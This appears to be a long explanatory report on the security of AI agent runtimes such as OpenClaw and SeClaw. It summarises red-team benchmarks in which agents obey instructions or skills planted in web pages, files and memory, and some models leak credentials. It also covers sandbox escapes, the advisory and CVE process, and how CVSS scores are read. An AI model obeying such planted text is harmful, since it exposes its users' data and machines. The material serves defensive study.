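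SeClaw gives some idea of what extra layers achieve. Niu and colleagues list 11 defences for agent runtimes, and SeClaw has eight of them, including a Docker sandbox and checks on skills and memory. They ran SafeClawArena on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw with five models each. On average, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw.

SeClaw's effect varied by model, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 69.7% on OpenClaw to 21.9% on SeClaw, a little under a third of the original rate. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell only from 21.9% to 20.9%. If the model and the runtime's defences were independent layers, the same proportional reduction would have brought Opus down to about 7%.

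With Opus, attacks through skills fell from 54% to 18%, but attacks on its saved memory and settings rose from 10% to 31.7%, and leaks of credentials and other data also increased. Niu and colleagues suggest one way this can happen. OpenClaw's agents write notifications as free text and can leave a password out, while SeClaw requires them to fill in a structured form, and some models put the password in it. A new layer can therefore create a way for data to leak that the old design didn't have.

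Some of SeClaw's defences had almost no measurable effect on the attacks they were meant to stop. Compared with OpenClaw, its memory checks lowered the success rate of the relevant attacks by one percentage point, and its filter for malicious instructions in documents lowered it by six. Its inspection of skill contents appeared to lower the rate by 66 points, but most of that drop came from not loading the plugins. These figures compare two whole runtimes, not one runtime with and without a single defence, so they cannot isolate each layer's contribution exactly. They are still a reason to distrust a long list of security features that has no test results.

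### Whether the results still hold

All four projects have changed since the tests, and OpenClaw had a very large release in August. The researchers also reported their findings to the developers. Some of the 16 attacks may no longer work, so the May totals can't be taken as a description of the current versions.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the same attacks on newer versions as of early October 2026. Pirch and colleagues plan to release their test cases once their paper is accepted, which would make a rerun easier. SafeClawArena came out in June but used versions from March, which are older than the ones Pirch and colleagues tested.

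The closest thing to a retest is *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw at their official default settings, along with several other runtimes but not IronClaw. A language model generated the attacks and the simulated websites and files needed to carry them out. The attacker could not message the agent, so it had to place instructions in material the agent would read.

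One set of 150 tests measured whether outside material could plant a malicious instruction or skill in the files the agent loads in later sessions. Another 150 tests started with the instruction already planted and measured whether the agent acted on it. The table gives averages over four models, or three for NemoClaw, which did not work with one of them.

| Runtime | Planting succeeded | Planted instruction worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
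|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% | 78.5% and 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 73.5% | 80.2% and 75.7% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% | 74.0% and 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% | 72.2% and 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% | 52.8% and 50.2% |

Nanobot did about as badly as OpenClaw in these tests, although it had blocked half of the 16 attacks in May. Its sandbox was on in May, but the new tests mostly involve files that the agent is supposed to read and update, and a sandbox normally leaves those accessible. For the same reason, NemoClaw's container gave it only a moderate advantage.

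While building the tests, Li and colleagues tried candidate attacks on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro and kept those that worked, so the percentages do not estimate how often a typical attack would succeed. This selection probably inflates the attack success rates for OpenClaw, particularly with that model, where 90.7% of the planted instructions worked. The study used models that were no longer the newest by October, so the tests may predate OpenClaw's August release.

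The October study makes it unlikely that ordinary updates have solved the problem for people who keep the default settings. It also weakens Li and colleagues' own claim that protection makes the more secure runtimes much less useful. The claim is true of SeClaw, which completed far fewer ordinary tasks. But ZeroClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.3% of the tasks in the planting tests, almost the same as OpenClaw's 76.0% with that model, and planting succeeded 18.7% of the time instead of 62.0%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, planting succeeded on ZeroClaw 63.3% of the time, so a runtime's good result with one model may not carry over to another.

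## How an advisory comes to exist

Most of the flaws described so far are public because somebody wrote an advisory, a notice that describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and identifies the fix. A GHSA is an advisory with a GitHub identifier. A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, and only an authorised CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one. Many flaws have both. Several databases then copy or rewrite the advisory text.

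### One flaw, from report to database

OpenClaw can use NVIDIA's OpenShell as its sandbox. In mirror mode, OpenClaw copies files between the host and sandbox workspaces. An outside laboratory, AntAISecurityLab, told the maintainers that this copying was unsafe. The code allowed any file from the sandbox onto the host and didn't check that copied paths stayed inside the intended folder, so a symbolic link could lead outside it.

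The maintainers needed two attempts to fix this. Their first change, on 25 March 2026, stopped mirror mode from copying hook files, which can make OpenClaw run code. Version 2026.3.28 included that change but could still follow symbolic links. A second change, on 30 March, excluded symbolic links from copying in both directions, and version 2026.3.31 included it. The maintainers explain this in a triage note, which OSV's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* (2026) reproduces.

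They published the advisory on 3 April, about three days after the release. It had no CVE until 28 April, when VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information and is also a CNA, published CVE-2026-41397 for the same flaw. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added its copy within 90 minutes. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31* credits the laboratory, but the public records do not give the date of its private report.

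The copies omit some detail. The advisory explains little beyond its title, so the triage note is the most useful part, but GitLab's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* (2026) leaves it out. GitLab also lists the flaw under its CVE number, in *CVE-2026-41397* (2026). OSV has two entries as well. The second, *CVE-2026-41397* (2026), which OSV generated from the CVE list, gives both changes as fixes without mentioning that the first was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-41397 Detail* also labels both as patches.

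A developer who maintains a modified copy of OpenClaw might therefore add only the first change and wrongly think the problem is solved. People who install ordinary releases are less likely to make this mistake, because all these databases list versions before 2026.3.31 as affected. The databases give the flaw different severity ratings.

Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, attributes much of the trouble with vulnerability databases to the time analysis takes and a constantly growing workload. He considers the most common complaints to be slow additions, conflicting information and missing entries.

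### Who decides, and what they gain

The mirror-mode flaw went through the usual steps in the usual order. Different people control them, and their interests only partly overlap.

| Step | Who decides | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The researcher | Credit, sometimes a bounty, and a fix before attackers learn of the flaw |
| Triage | The maintainers, using their security policy | Time for the reports that matter most to them |
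| Fix and release | The maintainers | Safer users and continued trust in the program |
| Advisory | The maintainers | Users who know that they need to update |
| CVE | A CNA, under the CVE programme's rules | Records that its customers' or users' tools can recognize |
| Copies | Each database's operator | Wider coverage, which may also help to sell a product |

GitLab, for instance, advertises its own scanning service on each advisory page.

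A project can publish a GHSA without outside coordination, but getting a CVE involves working with a CNA, providing formatted data and waiting, so many projects publish only the GHSA. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes a dispute over this in early 2026. OpenClaw had published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks, and VulnCheck wanted to evaluate 170 that had no CVE and that its customers had been asking about.

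VulnCheck tried to claim all 170 at once through "DIBS", an informal way for one CNA to tell the others that it intends to evaluate a flaw. It had also contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not answer, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, objected that DIBS applies to a particular vulnerability, not to everything from one supplier. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format.

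VulnCheck could still assign CVEs one at a time after the refusal, as it did for the mirror-mode flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026), the record of another OpenClaw flaw fixed in the same release, includes a scorecard for VulnCheck covering 6,516 records in 180 days, or about 36 a day. At this rate, VulnCheck probably has to rely heavily on what maintainers and researchers have already written.

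A CVE matters most to organisations whose security tools search only for CVEs. In the mirror-mode case, such a tool would have had no identifier to match for the four weeks between the release and the CVE. In a LinkedIn discussion that Gooding quotes, Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore said that many groups still ignore anything without a CVE, although more mature security teams regularly use other identifiers. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads security research at CIRCL, questioned the need for a CVE when a documented GHSA already exists.

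Dulaunoy's argument works for a person who reads OpenClaw's advisories directly, but less well for a company that depends on automatic alerts. A GHSA does not guarantee those alerts either, because GitHub's alert service, Dependabot, sends them only for advisories that GitHub has reviewed. Gooding cites a 2026 study of more than 288,000 entries in GitHub's database, which found that GitHub had reviewed only about 8%. GitHub reviewed the mirror-mode advisory on the day it appeared.

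### How a security policy shapes the record

A project's security policy tells researchers which reports its maintainers will treat as vulnerabilities. OpenClaw publishes a list of findings that its maintainers usually close without action unless the reporter demonstrates that a real boundary failed. Besides prompt injection on its own, the list includes:

- attacks that assume hostile users share one host or configuration
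- complaints that a logged-in operator can read the Gateway's sessions
- missing web protections on a service that only the same machine can reach
- unsigned Discord webhooks on incoming routes that OpenClaw's code does not contain

The last item concerns reports that are wrong. The others describe real behaviour that the maintainers consider acceptable under the trusted-operator model. Suppose Ana gives her brother an operator login to her Gateway, and he uses it to read her conversations with the agent. OpenClaw's maintainers would close a report about this, because a session identifier selects a conversation and was never meant to control who can read it. On a service for many unrelated customers, the same behaviour would be a serious flaw and would probably get a CVE.

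The excluded cases can change when the project rewrites its policy. In May 2026, OpenClaw's guidance assumed a personal assistant with one user, although it allowed a company team to share an agent for business. By September, OpenClaw treated a team whose members trust each other the same as a single operator, and described group chats and multi-user operation within such a team as supported. Mutually hostile users still have to run separate Gateways.

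OpenClaw also adds a standard paragraph to some advisories to limit their scope. GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026) describes a flaw in which a sandboxed session could reveal the workspace's real location on the host to a session it started. A longer paragraph then restricts the advisory to that feature and configuration, and repeats that operators, installed plugins and intentional local execution remain trusted unless something crosses a separate boundary. The paragraph helps readers work out whether the flaw matters to them, but it also restates the maintainers' side of a disputed question in a record that other databases copy.

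The same policy can also justify a higher severity rating. Only the owner's sessions could use OpenClaw's settings tool, but the flaw in it kept its high rating because, according to OSV, the maintainers regarded the tool's guard as the explicit boundary between the model and the operator.

### Duplicate, missing and late notices

The 25 March change fixed a related flaw in mirror mode that let a file from the sandbox become a hook and run on the host when the Gateway started. OpenClaw's maintainers described the flaw in a 7 April advisory, which is copied in GCVE's *GHSA-42mx-vp8m-j7qh* (2026). NVD published the corresponding CVE on 23 April. About two hours later, a new, unreviewed entry for the same flaw appeared in GitHub's database (GHSA-m563-373q-885c in GCVE's copy, 2026).

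The timing suggests that the new entry was imported automatically from NVD. It duplicated the maintainers' advisory despite linking to it. Its description also named OpenShell as the faulty product, although 2026.3.28 is an OpenClaw version number and the fix changed OpenClaw's code. GitLab's *GHSA-m563-373q-885c* (2026) shows that GitHub had withdrawn the entry by 4 May. Before the withdrawal, anyone counting GHSA numbers would have counted the same flaw twice.

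Withdrawn entries stay online so that old links keep working, but they can mislead people. GitLab's *GHSA-q94v-v6m9-jhq9* (2026) describes a flaw in the container where OpenClaw runs a browser for the agent. OpenClaw had turned off the browser's own sandbox, which left less protection if a web page exploited a browser bug. The entry duplicates GHSA-43x4-g22p-3hrq and carried a withdrawal notice by 24 March. In mid-May, GitLab's page still listed all versions as affected, with no solution available, although its description limits the flaw to versions before 2026.2.21. Someone who read only the summary fields might have abandoned OpenClaw months after the flaw was fixed.

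Other flaws have a database record but no fix, such as the one in Terrarium, an abandoned Python sandbox. Terrarium has no maintainer to triage the report or release a new version, so the database can only warn users.

A vendor can also close a report without publishing anything, as Cursor did after fixing the flaw in its command-line agent, or decline to treat a finding as a security issue, as Anthropic did with one of the Claude Cowork findings. Researchers can still publish their own account or ask another CNA for an identifier. If they do neither, users have no way to learn of the problem, and they can't tell from an empty advisory page whether the software has flaws.

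Developers who publish a fix before the notice normally do so deliberately, to give users time to update before attackers can read a description of the flaw. The interval for the mirror-mode flaw was only three days. OpenClaw fixed the leaked workspace location in version 2026.4.26, whose number suggests a late April release, but did not publish the advisory until 2 July.

A long delay between a fix and its advisory protects users less when the program is open source, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what changed. The risk is greater when the fix is incomplete. The changes in version 2026.3.28 made it clear that mirror mode had mishandled hooks, but links remained a problem until the next release. Users who update only after a security notice benefit least from an early fix.

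### NVD and the CVE programme in late 2026

NVD's analysts previously tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE, a process known as enrichment. NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, ended that policy on 15 April (NIST, 2026). NVD still lists every CVE, but its analysts now enrich only those that meet set criteria. SecurityWeek reports that they give first priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and aim to enrich these within one day. NIST also prioritises flaws in software it defines as critical. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of other CVEs, which it will analyse as resources allow.

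NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear its backlog. It moved the unprocessed entries that NVD had published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It has not set a number of CVEs to enrich in 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's total had passed 100,000, so enriching as many as in 2025 would cover at most about 42% of them.

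Growth seems to have accelerated during the autumn. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported just over 67,000 CVEs by 18 September and cited a forecast of 96,000 for the year. If both totals measure the same thing, the average rose from about 260 CVEs a day before that date to about 540 a day over the next two months.

NIST has also stopped routinely calculating its own score when the CNA has already supplied one, so readers can no longer expect a second score. The mirror-mode flaw reached NVD 13 days after the new policy began, and its NVD record has VulnCheck's score and a note that NVD's own assessment is not available. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, does add brief assessments to some records. In GCVE's record of the OpenClaw flaw, CISA noted the next day that it knew of no exploitation.

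NIST may change the system again. In August it asked the public how to modernise the NVD for research that uses AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposes four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

CISA funds the CVE programme, and MITRE runs it under contract. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the $57.8 million contract expired in April 2025, before CISA extended it by 11 months. In March 2026, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reported that a renegotiated contract had removed the approaching expiry date. Its sources said the money appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget.

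That settled the immediate danger, but the programme's long-term future was still in question. A month later, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (Help Net Security, 2026) described renewed uncertainty about it. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

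In September, CISA published a plan to improve CVE data. The plan includes possible metrics, such as how often records need correction, but no targets or deadlines. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures for judging progress.

An interruption in CVE funding would mainly affect organisations that rely on CVE numbers to find out what to patch. OpenClaw could still publish GHSAs, and OSV could still copy them.

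### Machine-made reports and the people who read them

Language models find real flaws, but they also produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, and maintainers have to investigate both. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the models that have accelerated reporting. In ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), the consultant Cian Heasley says AI is adding "noise as well as signal", with more reports that look credible and all need triage.

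In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers describe a similar flood of thousands of proposed code changes and issues. They recall some people submitting hundreds of proposals through automated systems that searched the project for anything to fix. Others copied existing proposals to build a record of accepted work, because the maintainers had treated such a record as a sign of trustworthiness.

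The maintainers now look for evidence of thought and testing, such as screenshots or a transcript of the contributor's conversation with an agent. They also use AI tools to review AI-generated contributions. The same methods could help with vulnerability reports, where a reproducible test is more useful than a polished description. But a model that reviews a report may make the same plausible mistake as the model that wrote it, so a person still has to check the result.

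The interview is indirect evidence about security work, because it mostly concerns code contributions and includes no figures for false vulnerability reports. GitHub also sells one of the review tools that the maintainers praise. OpenClaw is unusually well supported. The interviewees include OpenClaw Foundation staff and a Red Hat engineer, and the project has taken part in GitHub's security fund. A volunteer who maintains a small runtime alone has to judge each report without that help, and disproving false ones leaves less time to fix real flaws.

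## How to read an advisory, its score and the number of advisories

An OpenClaw advisory often shows its severity score first, but readers can't tell from the score whether the flaw affects them. For that they need the affected versions, the settings the flaw requires, the role or access the attacker must already have, the effect and the fix, preferably in that order.

### Reading one advisory

OSV's *GHSA-33hm-cq8r-wc49* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled images and other media for a sandboxed agent. OpenClaw trusted any file in the host's temporary folder, where many programs keep their working files, although that folder was outside the sandbox.

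| What Ana needs to know | Answer for this flaw |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | 2026.2.23 and earlier |
| Required settings | A sandbox that the operator relies on to keep file access inside one folder |
| Who the attacker must be | Someone who can control a reference to a media file |
| Effect | OpenClaw may read other programs' temporary files and send them out as attachments |
| Fix | 2026.2.24, which accepts only temporary folders that OpenClaw manages |

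Ana checks the version first because this is quick and often shows whether the advisory applies. She has to compare version numbers part by part, so 2026.2.9 is older than 2026.2.24 because 9 is less than 24. A project may also fix more than one release series. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that OpenClaw put the same group of fixes into both 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, a long-term support release.

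A flaw may require settings that most users don't have. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026) lists an OpenClaw flaw that affects only people who have added the `sort` utility to the list of programs that run without approval. Ana has never changed that list, so she can ignore the flaw. If her sandbox is off, the media flaw doesn't apply to her either, but only because her agent's commands can already read the temporary folder.

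Descriptions of the attacker are short and easy to miss. The `sort` flaw requires a "local privileged user", meaning someone who already has extra rights on the machine. The phrase "attacker-controlled media references" in the media advisory could cover anyone whose text reaches the agent.

It helps to read an advisory's full description because the title can suggest a different effect. The media advisory's title is about writing outside a boundary, but its description is about reading files and sending them elsewhere.

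Finally, Ana should check that the fixed version exists. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote the media advisory while the fix was still "planned", and added a note on 25 February once it was released. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), the record for the abandoned Python sandbox Terrarium, gives 1.0.1 as the last affected version, but there is no fixed release, so Ana can't assume that a later version is safe.

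### A score worked out by hand

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit organisation for security response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers behind it as well, in a coded line called a vector. Terrarium's vector starts with the CVSS version, 3.1, followed by eight codes. Each code answers one question, and most answers have a fixed weight:

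| Code | Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AV:L | Where does the attack come from? | Local access, not the network | 0.55 |
| AC:L | Does it depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | No | 0.77 |
| PR:N | What rights must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| UI:N | Must another person do something? | No | 0.85 |
| S:C | Does harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | Selects the formula |
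| C:H | How much secrecy is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| I:H | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| A:H | How much can the attacker put out of action? | High | 0.56 |

The calculation first combines the three kinds of harm, then adds a figure for how easy the attack is:

```
Combined harm  = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)         = 0.9148
Impact         = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)^15 = 6.048
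Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85                  = 2.515
Score          = 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.515)                            = 9.248
```

CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth and stops at 10, so the score is 9.3.

The answer about spreading harm, which CVSS 3.1 calls scope, changes the formula. If the scorer had answered no, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.9148, or 5.873, and the factor of 1.08 would not apply. The sum would be 8.388 and the score 8.4. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* gives the bands for version 3 scores: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. Answering no would therefore lower Terrarium's rating from critical to high.

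Whether a sandbox escape changes scope depends on where one component ends and the next begins. FIRST lists a sandbox as an example of a "security authority", a mechanism that controls access, and scope changes when harm crosses from one authority's area to another's. But FIRST also treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, even if the database has its own access rules. A scorer could similarly count a sandbox as part of the runtime it serves. For Terrarium, "scope changed" is the better answer, because the program existed to keep the code inside it away from the process outside.

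The constants are approximate. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity categories, and the consultancy Deloitte helped it adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched. The group accepted deviations of half a point, so a combination it considered high can score up to 9.3. The difference between 9.3 and 8.9 is a poor reason to fix one flaw before another.

### Scorers disagree about sandboxes

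Two escapes from enclave-vm, the JavaScript sandbox library, got very different scores within a month. OSV's *CVE-2026-22686* (2026), published in January, gives a score of 10.0 under CVSS 3.1, while OSV's *CVE-2026-25533* (2026), published in February, gives 6.4 under CVSS 4.0. GitHub assigned both CVEs, so the difference does not reflect a disagreement between organisations.

Version 4.0 drops the question about scope. According to Finite State's *all you need is exploit maturity*, people disliked it and found it hard to answer. Scorers now rate harm twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent system" the attack reaches.

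The January vector differs from Terrarium's in one answer, which is "network" instead of "local". This assumes that the attacker is on the internet and gets code to the library through the agent. The February scorer chose "local", which fits FIRST's definition better because the library itself doesn't listen on the network. That scorer also recorded no harm to the sandbox and high harm to everything beyond it, which assumes that the sandbox holds nothing of value and only the surrounding program can be harmed.

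The February answers, translated into version 3.1, are the same as Terrarium's and would give 9.3. The choice between network and local therefore accounts for only 0.7 of the 3.6 points between the two scores. The other 2.9 come from the change of version and the resulting difference in how harm is counted. A reader has to check the version at the start of the vector before comparing any two scores.

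OpenClaw's mirror-mode flaw, GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2, has two scores. Mondoo's *OpenShell Mirror Sync* lists 8.7 under version 4.0, with high harm to the vulnerable system and none beyond it. The February enclave-vm flaw was scored the opposite way, although both flaws let something out of a sandbox. The scorer must have counted the host as part of the vulnerable system. That is defensible, since the faulty copying code belonged to OpenClaw and ran on the host, but anyone searching version 4.0 vectors for harm beyond the vulnerable system would miss this escape.

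The security company Corgea displays a score of 9.6 for the same flaw, without a vector. If that is a version 3.1 score, the scorer must have decided that harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component, because 9.6 is impossible otherwise. Several combinations of the other answers give 9.6, so a reader can't tell which one the scorer chose. OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw "high", which matches the lower score.

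Similar scores for the same flaw can be based on conflicting descriptions of the attack. OSV's record for the media flaw has a score of 6.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.1 under CVSS 4.0. The 6.5 is for a network attacker with some existing rights who reads secrets, while the 6.1 is for a local attacker with no rights who alters another system. The advisory's description supports the first account of the harm.

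*Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists two severity scores, 9.6 (critical) and 6.3 (medium), for the Claw Chain flaw that allowed writes outside the sandbox.

### What the score leaves out

FIRST instructs scorers to assume the settings that make an attack possible. A flaw in an option that almost nobody uses can therefore score as high as one in the default installation. This keeps scores comparable between products, but users have to check whether the required option is on.

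A larger gap for agent runtimes is whether the model itself can trigger the flaw. Suppose a web page misleads Ana's agent into running a command that escapes its sandbox and takes over the host. CVSS 3.1 has no question about a model that follows a stranger's text, so the scorer has to fit the event into questions written for other software:

| Question | Answer that raises the score | Answer that lowers it |
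|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack come from? | The network, because the page did | Local access, because the command ran on the machine |
| What rights must the attacker have? | None, because the page's author has no account | Some, because the agent works with a user's rights |
| Must another person act? | No, because nobody approved the command | Yes, because Ana asked the agent to read the page |
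| Does harm spread? | Yes, from the sandbox to the host | No, because the sandbox is part of the runtime |

When the conditions are easy and all three kinds of harm are high, the left-hand answers give a score of 10.0 and the right-hand answers give 7.3. There is some support for the right-hand answers in FIRST's text. FIRST treats a malicious document that a person has to open as a local attack, and its question about other people also covers a process that a user started, which could describe an agent.

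Ana needs to know whether a stranger's text can lead her agent to the flaw, and she can't learn that from either number. The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) reports a disagreement about this. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote that the practical effect depends on the operator's configuration and on "whether lower-trust input can reach that path". Chinmohan Nayak, who found the flaws, said that an outside WhatsApp message could start the attack. Both can be right, because a message may reach the flaw in some configurations and not in others. The scores of 8.8, 8.8 and 8.4 don't show which case applies to Ana. The maintainers advise anyone who can't update at once to restrict the affected feature to trusted people or turn it off.

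The base score also does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, but CISA's brief assessments can help with that. For an OpenClaw command-filter flaw fixed in 2026.5.12, GCVE's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026) shows that CISA knew of no exploitation, did not consider the attack easy to automate, and judged the possible technical impact to be total. According to the summary, the flaw is dangerous when the affected feature is on, which is more useful for Ana to know than a more precise score.

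CVSS allows adjustments to the base score, but most publishers print only the base score. CVSS multiplies the score by 0.95 when an official fix exists. Terrarium has no fix, but one would lower its score from 9.3 to 8.9. Users can also change the answers behind the score to match their own setup. If Ana ran Terrarium in a virtual machine with little worth stealing or damaging, she could lower the ratings for all three kinds of harm from high to low, and the score would fall to 6.8.

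### Why the totals differ

Suwansathit and colleagues divide the 470 OpenClaw advisories they studied into three waves:

| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Average per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

They describe the first wave as a coordinated audit. The second arrived while the developers were still merging fixes for the first. They attribute the third to a more mature process for handling reports and a wider group of researchers.

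The advisories are spread unevenly over the program. The February column below comes from an earlier snapshot of 190.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories by 15 April | Share | Share in February |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| Command filter | 77 | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| Dispatch of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
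| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Model's context | 11 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Three other parts | 6 | 1.3% | 0% |

A component's share of advisories can fall without the component becoming safer. The command filter went from first place to third, but its advisories rose from 46 to 77. A component with a small share can still be dangerous. Of the container advisories, 41% were high or critical, close to the Gateway's 45%. Some Gateway flaws also let an attacker change the rules that the container depends on.

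Pirch and colleagues reported in May that OpenClaw had "over 100 CVEs", five of them critical and 41 high. Suwansathit and colleagues found seven critical advisories in the Gateway alone. The first paper counts CVEs and the second counts advisories. An advisory is included in the CVE total only after a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns it a number, and Gooding reported in March that 170 of OpenClaw's advisories had none. CertiK's *openclaw security report* (2026) lists more than 280 GitHub advisories and more than 100 CVEs for mid-March.

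The CVE total then grew quickly. *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* listed 401 CVE records in early June, so the figure in the May paper was probably already old. On another tracking site, *openclaw — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* listed 449 entries on 12 May and 581 on 22 July. The two sites' counts are inconsistent, and the second site wrongly describes OpenClaw as a threat-intelligence platform, so 581 is a rough figure. Corgea listed exactly 100 advisories in June, which may be a display limit, and marked some of them as duplicates.

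The total has risen since July. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), for example, covers a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's Slack connection published on 26 September. OpenClaw's GitHub security page is the best place to check the current number of its GHSAs, but it omits reports the maintainers have kept private.

The number of CVEs also doesn't measure how often attackers use the flaws. Of the 401 CVEs in June, 11 had a public exploit and none was in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of attacks, so attacks on home computers could easily be missing from the catalogue.

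### Neglect or scrutiny

A high number of advisories can mean that developers neglected security. CertiK argues that OpenClaw's developers first assumed a trusted local environment, and that the program's rapid spread made this assumption outdated. Suwansathit and colleagues add that each part of the program had its own rules for whom to trust, so the same kind of mistake could appear many times.

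A high number of advisories can also mean that many people were looking for flaws. AISLE, a security company, says its automated analyser found 15 of the first 73 disclosed flaws, more than any other source. The claim promotes AISLE's own product, but a famous program plausibly attracts researchers who would ignore an obscure one. Terrarium's record describes a single escape with no fix, so counting advisories alone would make Terrarium look far safer than OpenClaw.

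Automated searches make raw totals even harder to interpret. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's AI-driven search for flaws in other people's software. By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed and 1,654 as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. OpenClaw's advisories have at least passed its maintainers' review, so they are better evidence than unreviewed findings.

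Several advisories with the same root cause are the best evidence of neglect. For example, the 13 advisories about changeable sender names come from a single mistake. The total is therefore less alarming, because it is higher than the number of separate mistakes, but the repetition is a reason to worry more about the design.

The rules on shared folders show the same pattern. In one of the flaws Nayak reported, OpenClaw checked whether a requested folder was inside a forbidden one, but not whether it contained one. Version 2026.6.6 fixed this. The February repair already included a check on parent folders, so either that check never covered every case or a later change weakened it.

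The September audit that ClawBeat summarizes is more encouraging. The security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and OpenClaw fixed all that needed action. But the recurring causes included several internal names for the same thing and differences between what the program checked and what it later used, both kinds of mistake that OpenClaw had already repaired elsewhere. This evidence is also not fully independent, because ClawBeat's text is a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own account and the audit was part of an OpenAI programme.

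The time a project takes to fix flaws helps distinguish a busy project from an abandoned one. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* describes a flaw that let a malicious website guess the Gateway's password, which OpenClaw patched within 24 hours of the report. One fast fix is weak evidence of a project's usual speed, and it may be incomplete, as the first mirror-mode fix was. A fair measure would run from the private report to the first release that fully fixes the flaw, but advisories often omit the date of the report.

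A small runtime should have fewer advisories than a large one even if its developers are no more careful, because it has fewer features for researchers to examine and developers to get wrong. OpenClaw's 119 channel advisories cover 15 messaging platforms, an average of about eight each. Someone who connects only WhatsApp is not exposed to a flaw that is only in the Slack code.

The evidence suggests that both scrutiny and weak design contributed to OpenClaw's advisory count. Scrutiny explains much of why the list grew so quickly, and the maintainers fixed flaws promptly, so the project does not appear abandoned. The repeated mistakes still point to weak design, particularly in the early versions. A rival with five advisories may be better built, or fewer people may have examined it.

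## How a non-specialist can judge a runtime's protection

The eight questions below can help Ana decide whether to give a runtime a shell on her computer. Severity scores and advisory counts aren't enough to decide this. She can answer the first five questions mostly from the documentation and her own settings, and the last three from the project's public record.

| | Question | Where to look first |
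|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the sandbox on after a fresh install? | Configuration reference, then the runtime's own status command |
| 2 | Does the kernel or a virtual machine enforce it, or only the runtime's own checks? | Documentation on sandboxing |
| 3 | Can anything inside change the rules? | Tool permissions, and advisories about settings |
| 4 | Which files, sockets and keys does the host share with it? | Mounts and environment variables in the settings |
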